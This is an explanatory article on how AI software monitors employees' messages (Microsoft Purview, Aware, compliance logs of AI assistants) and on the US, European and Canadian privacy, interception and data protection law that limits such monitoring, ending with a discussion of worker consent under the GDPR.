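# Legal limits on AI monitoring of worker communications and what they imply for AI oversight

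## How AI reads messages at work

Automated monitoring of worker communications means using software, with or without AI, to collect and analyse employees' messages, including emails, chats, meeting transcripts and, more recently, the prompts that staff type into AI assistants. Employers use it to find harassment, leaks of confidential data and breaches of financial rules, and some use it to gauge morale. The software usually flags a message or a person for further attention. Interception law, data protection law and labour law all restrict this monitoring, but the restrictions differ sharply between Europe, the United States and elsewhere. Because these laws already govern software that monitors people and reports on them, they offer a starting point for deciding what AI systems may do when they oversee people in other settings.

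### The path of one message

Suppose an employee writes to a colleague in a private Microsoft Teams chat, "If they cut the bonus again I'll burn this place down." The employer uses Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance, a monitoring product for organisations that use Microsoft 365. An administrator must first write a policy listing the people and channels it covers and the conditions that count as a match. According to Microsoft, a policy can cover email, Teams chats, meeting transcripts, posts on the internal social network Viva Engage and prompts to the assistant Copilot. Connectors bring in messages from outside services such as Slack and WhatsApp.

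Monitoring software can capture messages from people whom the policy does not name. Microsoft's *Detect channel signals with communication compliance* describes a Teams channel with three members, only one of them under a policy that covers incoming messages. The software can still flag posts by the other two, because the covered member technically receives them. The original message stays where it was, under the organisation's ordinary retention rules. The software works on a copy and keeps that copy for as long as the policy exists, even if the writer leaves the firm and the firm deletes the mailbox.

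The system then classifies each message. The simplest method is a keyword rule, which looks for listed words or patterns. A rule for "burn" would catch both the message about the bonus and a finance team's note about the company's burn rate. A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from examples labelled by people, here as threats or as harmless. It scores each new message, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. Microsoft supplies ready-made classifiers for threats, discrimination and targeted harassment, and others for regulated firms that cover money laundering, stock manipulation and customer complaints. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, processes the message along with written instructions and any earlier messages the operator supplies. It can classify the message as anger about pay rather than a plan to commit arson. All of these methods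 make mistakes, and Microsoft lists false positives among its product's limitations.

When a group of messages meets a policy's conditions, Purview raises an alert with a severity level. A reviewer, often from a compliance or human resources team, opens it and sees the text with the triggering words highlighted. Pseudonyms replace the names by default. The reviewer can also see the sender's earlier warnings and escalations, and the software flags repeated behaviour. The reviewer can then close the alert, report it as a misclassification, warn the sender, delete the message from Teams or pass the case to investigators, who can preserve and export the material for legal proceedings.

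Microsoft states that a human must always review a flagged message and that the software takes no action alone. But a run of bad-tempered messages can bring the sender under closer surveillance before any reviewer has read them, if the employer links Communication Compliance to Insider Risk Management, a second product that looks for staff who might steal data or sabotage systems. According to Microsoft, anyone who sends five or more messages within 24 hours that the classifiers rate as potentially risky then automatically falls under the insider-risk policy. The policy that detects these messages covers every user in the organisation unless someone narrows it.

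### What language models changed

An employer that wanted to know what messages meant, and not only which words they contained, used to have to train a classifier for each category of interest or pay someone to read a sample. Purview's template for financial rules still uses sampling, with a default review rate of 10%, while its template for threats and harassment has a rate of 100%. Employers sample because reading every message would take too long. If 10,000 people each send 50 messages a day, someone who spent five seconds on each would need almost 700 hours to read one day's 500,000 messages. A language model can process the same volume for a small fraction of the wages, and a compliance officer can change what it looks for by rewriting a sentence of instructions, without new labelled examples.

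A roadmap notice for Microsoft's own product announces classifiers for hate and violence that were built with large language models and score severity across languages. After a message is flagged, a reviewer can also use Copilot, a language-model assistant, to summarise the message and its attachments, if together they total at least 100 words, and to answer follow-up questions about them, according to Microsoft's *Describe Communication Compliance*.

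Automated reading makes it easier to combine many messages into a picture of one person. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report, Wilneida Negrón of the nonprofit Coworker says AI and data science let employers assemble "dossiers" they can use to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. However, the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring technologies, notes that many systems use no AI and still rely on simple data collection, fixed rules or human analysis.

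### Aware, and the logs of AI assistants

Purview mainly produces a queue of suspect messages, while Aware, now owned by the security company Mimecast, also labels ordinary conversation. According to a brochure for its Teams version, Aware indexes every word of private chats, marks whether the writer later edited or deleted a message, and classifies the text for sentiment and toxic speech. Investigators can then search the archive by person or keyword and filter it by negative, neutral or positive sentiment, according to a datasheet that lists human resources and legal teams among the users (Mimecast, 2024). Aware would probably label the message about the bonus negative whether or not anyone took it for a threat.

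Aware also differs from Purview at the last step, because an employer can set it to act on a message without waiting for a reviewer. According to Mimecast's current product page, *Aware*, the software can automatically redact a message, quarantine it or replace it with a notice of removal.

Some of Aware's reports describe groups of workers without naming anyone. 9to5Mac's *AI monitoring employees for ‘thought crimes’ in apps like Slack and Zoom*, which relays reporting by CNBC, quotes Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, as saying that such a report might show, for example, that workers over 40 in one region dislike a new policy because of its cost. A breakdown by age, location, division and length of service can still single out one employee. A separate Aware tool flags individuals. The article names Chevron, Delta, Starbucks, T-Mobile and Walmart among the companies said to use such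 systems. Aware put its total at more than 20 billion interactions from more than three million employees, or roughly 6,700 per person.

Logs of prompts to AI assistants give the employer a transcript with no judgement about the writer, and a separate tool sorts the messages. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a feed that lets organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu import their users' conversations into security or legal-search software. An employee can lock a chat behind a PIN, but authorised administrators still receive its messages through the feed. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, and customers can keep them longer by downloading them continuously.

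According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, an activity feed for its business customers holds six years of records of who did what and when, without message text. With a different access key, an employer on the Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve chats, uploaded files and transcripts of sessions in which Claude worked on an employee's computer. Those transcripts include the employee's prompts, Claude's answers and the text Claude read from files, up to a size limit. Chat content stays available indefinitely by default. If an employee deletes a chat, the employer can still see that it existed but cannot recover the text. These records contain no message text from work that employees do through Claude's programming interface with an API key.

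Unlike such logs, Purview can assess how risky a user's activity is. Microsoft says the events it records include visits to AI websites, prompts and responses, and any sensitive information they contain. How much text it captures depends on the employer's settings and on the app. For AI apps that the employer does not manage, it can collect prompts typed in the Edge browser but not the replies. One ready-made policy, "Detect Risky AI Usage", uses prompts and responses to help calculate a user's risk level. An employee who asks Copilot for help with a letter of complaint about the bonus may therefore leave a record in the same system that scans the chats.

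### How common monitoring is

None of the main surveys measures how many employers use AI to read messages. They cover monitoring in general, and British estimates of it since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%, according to the UK government. The government attributes the spread to differences in how monitoring is defined, which technologies and sectors are covered, and how much respondents know. The estimates also depend heavily on who answers the question.

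The low figures come from individuals describing their own experience. One in five UK tech workers reported monitoring software in a snapshot survey by the union Prospect, according to Computer Weekly's *One in five tech workers subject to workplace surveillance*. In an August 2023 poll of 1,012 UK adults by the ICO (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, 19% believed that a current or former employer had monitored them in at least one of nine ways, from timekeeping to screenshots. Of these, 40% named the monitoring of timekeeping and access, and 25% named the monitoring of emails, files, calls or messages. The 25% is based on about 190 people and equals roughly 5% of all the adults polled. It also depends on people having noticed the monitoring, and software that scans messages in the background is hard to notice.

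In November 2021, an Opinium poll found a higher rate, with one in three British workers reporting some form of digital monitoring, according to LabourList's *Surveillance isn't new* (2022). Ten per cent reported that their employer tracked how quickly they responded to emails or chats, which does not involve reading the messages.

Managers are better placed to know what monitoring their organisations use, but many do not know either. The estimate that one in three organisations monitor digital activity comes from a Chartered Management Institute poll of over 900 UK managers, published in September 2025. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports that 36% said their organisation monitored the online activity of on-site staff, 32% said so of hybrid staff and 30% of remote staff. ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management* reports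 that nearly as many managers did not know what tracking took place. Management-Issues also gives a figure of 35% for checks on the content of emails, but does not say whether that is a share of all managers or only of those whose organisations monitor. If it is only of those whose organisations monitor, about one organisation in eight checks what emails say.

The 85% comes from ExpressVPN (2025), a survey of 1,000 UK employers. It counted any use of online monitoring technology, which could include tools that don't monitor messages. A companion survey of 1,500 American employers, ExpressVPN's *1 in 6 U.S. Workers Would Quit Over Workplace Surveillance* (2025), put the figure at 74%. ExpressVPN sells privacy software and benefits from concern about surveillance, so its numbers deserve less weight than the institute's.

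The UK government presents the one-in-three figure as a rise from "1 in 5 employers" in the ICO's 2023 research. The figures are not comparable, because the ICO polled members of the public about themselves and the Chartered Management Institute polled managers about their organisations. Monitoring may well have grown between 2023 and 2025, but these surveys cannot show by how much.

### Three bodies of law

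Interception law, which grew out of the rules on wiretapping, forbids people to listen to or copy other people's communications without authority, and breaking it can be a crime. The main American statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, and the main British one is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications on public networks. These laws allow employers some interception, for instance where the people communicating have consented. American law also treats messages in transit differently from stored ones, which matters for products that work on copies of messages.

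Data protection law governs how employers handle information about people, however they obtained it. The main model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and which the UK retains in amended form. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including both the message about the bonus and the flag on it. An employer needs a lawful basis for processing such data, such as consent, a legal duty or a legitimate interest. To rely on a legitimate interest, the employer must have a real interest, need the processing to pursue it, and balance it against the worker's rights. The employer may not collect messages for one stated purpose and then use them for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation. It must also write an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing, and the UK government counts profiling and continuous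 monitoring as reasons for one. Workers can ask to see what the monitoring has gathered about them. Extra safeguards apply to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly serious effects. The United States has no general federal counterpart, although California's consumer privacy statute has covered employees since 2023.

Labour law governs who has a say before monitoring begins and what the employer may do with the results. In much of continental Europe, a works council, a body elected by a firm's employees, has legal rights to information, consultation or consent. German works councils have the strongest rights, including co-determination over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance, so an employer cannot introduce such systems alone. American law relies more on protected activity, which is conduct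 that the law shields from retaliation. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and conditions. Two colleagues complaining about a bonus may be protected even when a classifier rates their words as a threat. British employers must discipline and dismiss fairly and must not discriminate, whether or not software informed the decision. In its consultation, which closed on 30 September 2026, the UK government asked whether employers should also have to engage with workers or unions before introducing monitoring.

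## When a work message is legally private

An employer needs little justification to read a message sent on its system if the worker has no privacy in it. American law comes close to denying workers any such privacy when employers run their own systems and warn their staff. European courts hold that workers keep some privacy on the employer's equipment even after a warning, so most European disputes are about the employer's reasons for monitoring. Canada's Supreme Court has given public school teachers constitutional protection at work. None of these legal systems developed its rules for software that can process every message, and they differ on whether such processing intrudes on anyone before a person looks.

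### Federal exceptions in the United States

Violators of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of the Act, *Privacy* (2012). Employers avoid liability mainly through the Act's exceptions and its narrow definition of interception.

One exception is consent, which federal law requires from only one party to the conversation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* notes that consent can be implied, though consent does not protect someone who intercepts a message to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An employee who sees a login notice about monitoring and keeps typing has probably consented, even if they had little choice.

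Another exception, which dates from when a supervisor might listen on an extension, covers telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts require the employer to have a legitimate business reason and to monitor routinely, and some appeals courts also require it to notify employees. Providers of communication services have a similar exception, which a court in Illinois has applied to AI. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes Lisota v. Heartland Dental, in which a caller to a dental clinic sued over a RingCentral phone service that transcribed calls, summarised them and analysed their sentiment. In January 2026 the judge dismissed the federal claim because RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform" and the analysis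 was part of that service. On this reasoning, a provider that builds AI analysis into its core product is safer under federal law than one that mines calls for a separate business such as advertising.

Courts generally find an interception only when someone captures a message in transit. In Fraser v. Nationwide (2003), an insurance company searched its own server for an agent's emails. FindLaw's *Employers Do Not Violate the ECPA by Accessing Employee E-mails* explains that this was not an interception, because the emails had already reached their destination or left the outbox.

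A separate part of the Act, the Stored Communications Act, protects stored messages, but it exempts access authorised by the provider of the communication service. The court in Fraser applied this exemption to Nationwide because the company administered its own email system. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, any company or public body that gives people the means to communicate can be a provider, whatever its main business. An American employer with its own mail server can therefore search the mail stored there without breaking this statute. The employer's position is less certain when an outside company holds the messages, as the case of a police sergeant's pager showed.

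### Sergeant Quon's pager

The leading U.S. case on public employees' messages is the Supreme Court's *Ontario v. Quon* (2010). The city of Ontario, California, gave Jeff Quon, a sergeant in its police SWAT team, a pager that could send texts. Quon had signed a computer policy under which users should expect no privacy, and a lieutenant told officers that the city would treat texts like email. But the lieutenant also told Quon that he did not intend to audit the messages, and suggested that Quon could instead reimburse the city for going over the monthly character limit, which Quon did several times.

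The lieutenant eventually tired of collecting the money. The police chief then ordered transcripts for August and September 2002 to find out whether the limit was too low for work. Many of the messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. An internal investigator removed everything Quon had sent off duty and counted 456 messages during working hours in August, of which at most 57 were about police work. The department allegedly disciplined Quon, who sued.

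The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, including when the government is an employer. In City of Ontario v. Quon (2010), a police chief had reviewed text messages that Quon, an officer, sent on a city-issued pager. The Supreme Court assumed that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy but did not decide the point. It ruled for the city because the chief had a legitimate work-related purpose and the review covered only two months of messages. A lower court had listed less intrusive methods, such as warning Quon in advance or asking him to black out personal messages, but the Supreme Court held that a search can be reasonable even if a less intrusive one was available.

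The justices deliberately left the privacy question undecided because they thought it too early to say how workplace norms would develop. They noted that employees might see texting as essential to self-expression, but that they might equally be able to buy their own phones. They also did not decide whether the people who had exchanged messages with Quon, including his wife and a colleague, had any privacy of their own. The same question arises when monitoring software captures messages from people the monitoring policy does not name.

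The appeals court in the same case had also held that Arch Wireless, the company that stored the texts, violated the Stored Communications Act by giving them to the city, even though the city paid for the accounts. The Supreme Court declined to review that holding. A business whose chats are stored on another company's servers therefore cannot assume that paying for the service gives it a right to their contents. Its contract with the provider and its notices to staff matter more.

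The Fourth Amendment does not apply to private employers. Their workers can still sue under the wiretap statutes or for intrusion upon seclusion, a civil wrong that also depends on whether the worker could reasonably expect privacy. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises that American employers can "mostly negate" such expectations through clear notice. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of electronic monitoring. Delaware employers must give it each day that employees use their email or internet service, unless the employees have acknowledged a one-time notice. These laws do not stop employers from reading workers' messages. California goes further and requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate.

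A work message may stay private if the employer's monitoring notice is vague. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, by Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, discusses Stengart v. Loving Care (2010), in which New Jersey's highest court protected emails that an employee had exchanged with a lawyer through a personal account on a company laptop. The company's policy was ambiguous, and the employee also had an unusually strong claim because courts protect communications between lawyers and clients more closely than most. A complaint to a colleague about a bonus, sent through the employer's own Teams account under a clear policy, would get much less protection.

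### When the AI vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Some states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require every party's consent for at least some kinds of recording or interception. The California Invasion of Privacy Act has produced most of the recent litigation over AI. California adopted it in 1967 to deal with telephone tapping, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026). Section 631 of the act forbids anyone to read a message in transit, or try to learn its meaning, without the consent of all parties. It also forbids using information obtained this way or helping the eavesdropper. Victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving loss, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025).

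Section 631 does not treat a party to a conversation as an eavesdropper, so a company may listen to its own customer calls. It is less clear whether an AI vendor hired by the company may listen too. *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out two tests. Under the "extension" test, the vendor is the company's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the recordings for itself. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is an outsider if it could use the data for its own purposes, even if it does not. Judges who favour the capability test note that the statute punishes use separately, and argue that this ban would add nothing if eavesdropping already required use.

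Eliza Taylor had phoned a California Domino's to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's voice assistant took the call. ConverseNow's website advertised a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations. The judge adopted the capability test and let the case proceed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that another federal judge had reached a similar result in February 2025 in a case about Google's call-centre software, rejecting Google's argument that it had not trained its models on the calls. Farley and Saladrigas report that a third judge applied the test in November 2025 to Invoca, whose software spots phrases and detects sentiment in customer calls.

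The ruling closest to office life concerns Otter, an AI service that transcribes meetings. The plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded them without every participant's consent and used the conversations to train its models. Otter replied that it only serves whoever hosts the meeting. In August 2026 the court let the plaintiffs argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that federal wiretap claims also went forward. But Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that the judge found several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

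All four vendors lost at an early stage, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Plaintiffs have done worse when they had to produce evidence. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against a customer who had used a chat window on the Converse shoe company's website. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the evidence showed at most that the vendor could read the messages, not that it had read any in transit. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer’s Website Chat Feature* (2026) describes a retailer that won on similar grounds after its expert showed that the vendor could not have intercepted chats in transit. These rulings are consistent with the capability test, which concerns who counts as an outsider. A plaintiff who passes that test must still prove that the outsider read something in transit.

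*The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the test may fail for another reason. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and an appeals court held in Popa v. Microsoft that routine tracking of a website visitor did not cause one. The judges in Lisota and Otter still found that secretly capturing conversations was enough of an injury, which is closer to traditional eavesdropping than tracking clicks is.

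The original version of California's Senate Bill 690 could have ended much of this litigation. It would have exempted technology used for "a commercial business purpose", according to Troutman's *SB 690 Amended* (2026). GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 690* (2026) records that the governor signed a much narrower version on 30 September 2026. The signed version restricts private suits over "pen registers", devices that log where communications come from and go to. It does not change sections 631 and 632, the provisions behind the AI vendor cases, according to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026).

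A California employer's legal risk therefore depends on the vendor's contract and on how the software works. A vendor allowed to train its own models on staff conversations looks more like an outsider than one allowed only to return results to the employer. A tool that transcribes a meeting live is riskier than one that scans copies of delivered chats, because the copies may no longer be in transit. Fisher Phillips' *AI Call Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up* warns that the employer can also face a claim for helping the vendor. However, callers and meeting participants brought the cases above, not workers whose employer had scanned their internal chats. The employer may not be a party to a chat between two colleagues, so even a vendor that counts as its extension might need both colleagues' consent. Employers will argue that staff consented by accepting a monitoring policy, but people outside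 the firm who write to its staff have not accepted one.

### Private life on the employer's equipment in Europe

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. In Niemietz v. Germany (1992), a case about the search of a lawyer's office, the European Court of Human Rights held that private life can include professional activity. The court reasoned that most people form many of their relationships at work and cannot always separate their working and private lives. Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026), an account of a seminar at Bocconi University, reprints this passage from the judgment. Frank Hendrickx, one of the seminar's speakers, rejects the idea that an employer's authority automatically reduces what workers may expect to keep private.

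The court applied this principle to office telephones in Halford v. United Kingdom (1997). Alison Halford, one of Britain's most senior policewomen, had brought a sex discrimination case against her force, and the force probably tapped her office phone to gather material against her. Nobody had warned her that the force might listen to her calls, and she used one of her two office phones for private calls with its permission. The court found that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. It also found a breach of Article 8, because British interception law did not then cover an employer's internal network. Parliament extended the law to private networks in 2000.

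Copland v. United Kingdom (2007) extended the protection to email and internet use. Lynette Copland was an assistant to the principal of a Welsh college, and the deputy principal had her phone, email and web use monitored. According to the government, the college looked at the numbers she called, the addresses she wrote to and the websites she visited, but did not read her messages. The court still found a breach. It held that collecting and storing this information without her knowledge interfered with her private life, even if the college never used it against her. An American court would have struggled to find an interception on the same facts, because federal wiretap law protects the contents of communications.

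Halford and Copland had received no warning, so their cases did not settle whether an employer could remove all privacy by giving one. The court later held in Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017) that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

France's highest civil court had taken a similar position in its Nikon ruling of 2 October 2001. Nikon France had dismissed an employee for running a side business during working hours, relying on files in a folder marked "personal" on his work computer. The court held that employees have a right to private life even at work and during working hours, so an employer may not read their personal messages even if it has banned private use of the computer. The French rule conflicts with the American advice that banning personal use removes expectations of privacy.

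Later French rulings limited Nikon by presuming that files and messages on work equipment are professional unless the worker has marked them as personal or private. Libert v. France (2018) tested that presumption. The French national railway, SNCF, had dismissed Eric Libert after finding forged certificates and a large number of pornographic images on his work computer. He had named the drive "personal data". The French courts held that this label did not identify the files as private, partly because SNCF's rules required staff to use the word "private". The European court accepted that an employee's clearly marked files could fall under Article 8, but found, by six votes to one, that France had not breached it.

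A rule that depends on labels suits a manager who opens one folder at a time, but it is harder to apply to chat, where people change subject from one line to the next and rarely mark a message as private. Software that classifies every message would also process those marked private, unless the employer set it to skip them.

In Germany, the dispute is about whether an employer who lets staff use work email privately becomes a telecoms provider. German law binds providers to telecommunications secrecy, and their staff can commit a crime by disclosing what they learn about customers' communications. For many years the German data protection authorities held that such an employer was a provider. On that view, the employer could not safely search a mailbox that held private emails, even for business ones. Several regional labour courts disagreed, including Berlin-Brandenburg's in 2011 and 2016,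 reasoning that an employer provides email so that its own staff can do their jobs and does not sell communications to outsiders. The data protection authority of North Rhine-Westphalia has since adopted the courts' view.

Under the stricter reading, an employer that tolerates private messages takes on more liability than one that forbids them, and many German firms have banned private use for this reason. The labour courts' reading seems better for both workers and employers, because it removes a reason for such bans and the GDPR still applies to both private and professional emails.

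### Canada's teachers

The Supreme Court of Canada's *York Region District School Board v. Elementary Teachers’ Federation of Ontario* (2024) arose from a private conversation between two teachers, who kept a shared log about problems at work in a personal, password-protected cloud document. One of them left the log open on a school board laptop in an empty classroom. The principal, who already knew about the log, touched the mousepad, read what appeared, scrolled through the rest and photographed the screen. The board then reprimanded both teachers in writing.

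A labour arbitrator upheld the reprimands after balancing the teachers' privacy against the board's interest in managing its workplace. The Supreme Court set that decision aside. It held that Ontario's public school boards are governmental bodies, so section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects their teachers at work. The arbitrator should have applied section 8 and not only the principles arbitrators had developed for workplace disputes. Employment lawyers Santesteban and Elder (2024) write in *Case Summary* that the Supreme Court itself found the search unreasonable, but the Court's own plain-language summary attributes that finding to the Ontario Court of Appeal.

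The ruling covers Ontario's public school boards, and its reasoning extends to other governmental employers. Private employers fall under provincial and federal privacy statutes, which vary. Ontario requires firms with 25 or more employees to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but Baker McKenzie stresses that the requirement creates no new privacy rights. Quebec requires monitoring to have a legitimate purpose and to intrude as little as possible.

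### Whether a machine can intrude

Quon, Libert and the Ontario teachers objected to people looking at their messages or files. The customers and meeting participants who sued AI vendors objected mainly to software, and a classifier might process a worker's messages for years without any person seeing one. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, argued in the Washington Post in December 2005 that such processing does not invade privacy. He was defending electronic surveillance by American intelligence agencies. He reasoned that a computer is not sentient, so nobody learns anything when it sifts through messages, and that an invasion can begin only when a person reads what the computer has selected. He argued that the sifting even protects privacy, because it keeps most messages away from human readers.

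The argument is most persuasive when the alternative is a human reader. Suppose a firm's staff send 500,000 messages a day and its compliance team reads a random 10% of them, or 50,000 messages, nearly all innocent. If a classifier instead flags one message in a thousand for review, the team reads 500. Most workers would probably prefer the classifier, and few object to the spam filter that already scans their email. The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea in Illinois v. Caballes (2005), when it held that a police dog's sniff at a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because it could reveal only illegal drugs.

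A workplace classifier reveals much more than contraband. Threats may be crimes, but "negative sentiment" is lawful, and the software also flags jokes and misread remarks. The security expert Bruce Schneier answered arguments like Posner's more generally in a 2014 essay, *Surveillance by Algorithm*. He wrote that people do not mind a dog seeing them undressed because the dog cannot understand or pass on what it sees. A computer can store what it processes and report it to a person later, and its output can affect people's lives. For instance, Microsoft's products can place an employee under closer surveillance before any reviewer has opened a message.

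European courts have held that automated analysis can intrude on privacy even if no person reads the data. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union examined a French law that made telecoms companies run automated analysis on their users' connection data to detect possible terrorist threats. The court held that the analysis itself interfered with privacy, regardless of what happened to the results. It allowed such analysis only against a serious threat to national security, and required a person to re-examine any match before the authorities acted on it. The case concerned data about communications, such as times and locations. The court regards general access to the content of communications as still more serious.

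The European Court of Human Rights took a more graduated view in Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021), a case about bulk interception by British intelligence. It held that Article 8 applies from the moment of collection and that the interference with privacy grows as the agencies filter the messages, examine them and use the results. Collection alone is not especially serious if the agencies immediately discard what they do not need.

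That concession matters because the best objection to the European position is that it covers too much. If all automated analysis interferes with privacy, then so do spam filters and virus scanners, and finding an interference does little to clarify what an employer may do. European law counts harmless scanning as an interference and then permits it as justified. Employers must therefore explain even trivial uses of software, but a court can examine a system before it has harmed anyone. On Posner's view, a worker would have to wait until a person had read something.

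American interception law does not clearly support Posner's view either. The federal statute defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication through a device, without mentioning a human listener. California's Supreme Court went further in Ribas v. Clark (1985), which the judge in Taylor relied on, by objecting to an unannounced second listener "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". Consent and their role as providers protect American employers more than any rule that machines cannot eavesdrop does.

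Posner's argument is strongest for a system that scans a message, finds nothing and keeps no record of it. Purview and Aware both keep records that people can consult later. Aware may label an employee's chats negative for a year without anyone reading them, but a manager who later wants a reason to dismiss that employee can search those records.

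## What can justify monitoring: consent, business interest and legal duty

Even where workers keep some privacy in their office chats, a European employer may read them if it has a lawful basis. The GDPR lists six, and three matter most for monitoring: the worker's consent, the employer's legitimate interest and a legal duty. European regulators reject consent in nearly all workplaces, so most employers there rely on legitimate interest. American employers can usually rely on consent, which courts infer when workers keep using a system after being notified of monitoring. In both Europe and the United States, the law requires financial firms to record and check certain messages.

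### The "freely given" test

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board, on which national regulators sit, treats consent as free only if people have a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it (*Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, 2020). If an employer puts consent into terms that workers cannot negotiate, the board presumes that it is not free. Article 7 of the GDPR also requires the employer to be able to prove that the worker agreed. A monitoring clause deep in an employment contract would almost certainly fail these tests, even if the worker signed it.

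The board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, had already applied this reasoning to workplace monitoring in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017). It advised that consent was "highly unlikely" to be a valid basis at work unless employees could refuse without adverse consequences. Workers can seldom refuse freely because they depend on their employer. The Working Party thought refusal was especially likely to harm workers when the employer wanted to track their behaviour over time, as in message monitoring. It also said that employees do not consent by leaving a device's default settings unchanged.

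The EDPB does give an example of valid consent. A film crew plans to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. To meet the same standard for sentiment analysis of Teams chats, an employer would have to let objectors use Teams without the analysis and make sure no manager held their refusal against them. That might work for a morale survey, but it would defeat a system meant to catch threats or leaks, because the people responsible could opt out.

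Consent is also an unreliable basis for the employer, because workers may withdraw it at any time. According to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*, the Greek regulator holds that an employer may not then continue monitoring on a different legal basis.

German law is somewhat more open to employee consent. Under the state of Hesse's data protection act, as under the federal one, courts must consider the worker's dependence, but consent may be freely given if the worker gains a legal or economic advantage or shares the employer's interest. In its explanatory notes to the federal rule, the legislature gave the example of being allowed to use work IT privately. By that reasoning, a worker could agree to some checks on a mailbox in return for being able to send personal emails from it.

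The European Parliament concludes in Recital K of its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (17 December 2025) that consent should not be a lawful ground for automated monitoring at work. Parliament asks the European Commission to propose legislation, but the resolution does not bind employers.

### Consent by continued use

American courts generally do not ask whether the worker could have refused monitoring without losing the job. But consent inferred from a notice has limits. In Watkins v. L.M. Berry (1983), a company had told its sales staff that it monitored sales calls and would listen to personal calls only long enough to recognise them as personal. A supervisor allegedly listened while Carmie Watkins talked to a friend about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that Watkins had consented only to the monitoring the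 policy described. In Deal v. Spears (1992), two shop owners had warned an employee that they might monitor calls to reduce personal use of the phone. Another appeals court found no consent, because the owners had not told the employee that they were actually monitoring calls.

Employers can avoid both problems by drafting a broad policy and repeating it. Baker McKenzie recommends reminding employees when they log on or swipe a badge. A worker who clicks past a daily reminder that the firm monitors all messages for any lawful purpose will struggle to argue that a new classifier goes beyond that policy.

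Canadian law varies by province. According to Baker McKenzie, Quebec employers must obtain consent to all monitoring. Private employers in Alberta and British Columbia generally need consent to collect personal information, unless collecting it is reasonable for managing the employment relationship. Alberta employers must also notify current staff. The reasonableness test may protect workers better than Quebec's consent rule alone would, since employers must meet it even when workers are afraid to object. But Quebec also requires monitoring to be proportionate.

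### Whether refusing consent is paternalistic

An engineer with several job offers might choose a firm that scans employees' chats because it pays 10% more. If the law gives the engineer's consent no weight, it overrides an adult's judgement about their own privacy, even though data protection law is meant to give people control over their data.

Niezna and Davidov (2023), in *Consent in Contracts of Employment*, place consent on a continuum between enthusiastic choice and duress. They argue that most employment falls in between, because people need wages and cannot easily get them elsewhere. The problem remains even for well-paid employees, who work under the employer's direction and face significant barriers to leaving. They also distinguish employment from matters such as religion or romance, where society protects choice because it considers no option better than another. Labour law instead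 sets defaults that are presumed to be in workers' interests, and allows workers to give them up only in some circumstances.

This reply is stronger three years after the engineer is hired than on the day of hiring, because by then the firm is introducing a new classifier and the engineer has a mortgage or a visa tied to the job. The engineer could not have given informed consent at hiring to a tool that did not yet exist. Other reasons to discount the engineer's consent do not question anyone's judgement. The engineer's chats contain other people's words, and if most of a team agrees to monitoring, those who refuse become conspicuous.

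The charge of paternalism is also somewhat weaker because rejecting consent as a justification does not ban monitoring. An employer with a good enough reason can still rely on a legitimate interest. The Parliament's proposals go further and would prohibit employers from processing private communications, including exchanges with other workers, except under a legal duty or to protect someone's life. The charge is much harder to answer in that case, because neither the worker's wishes nor an ordinary business reason could justify the processing.

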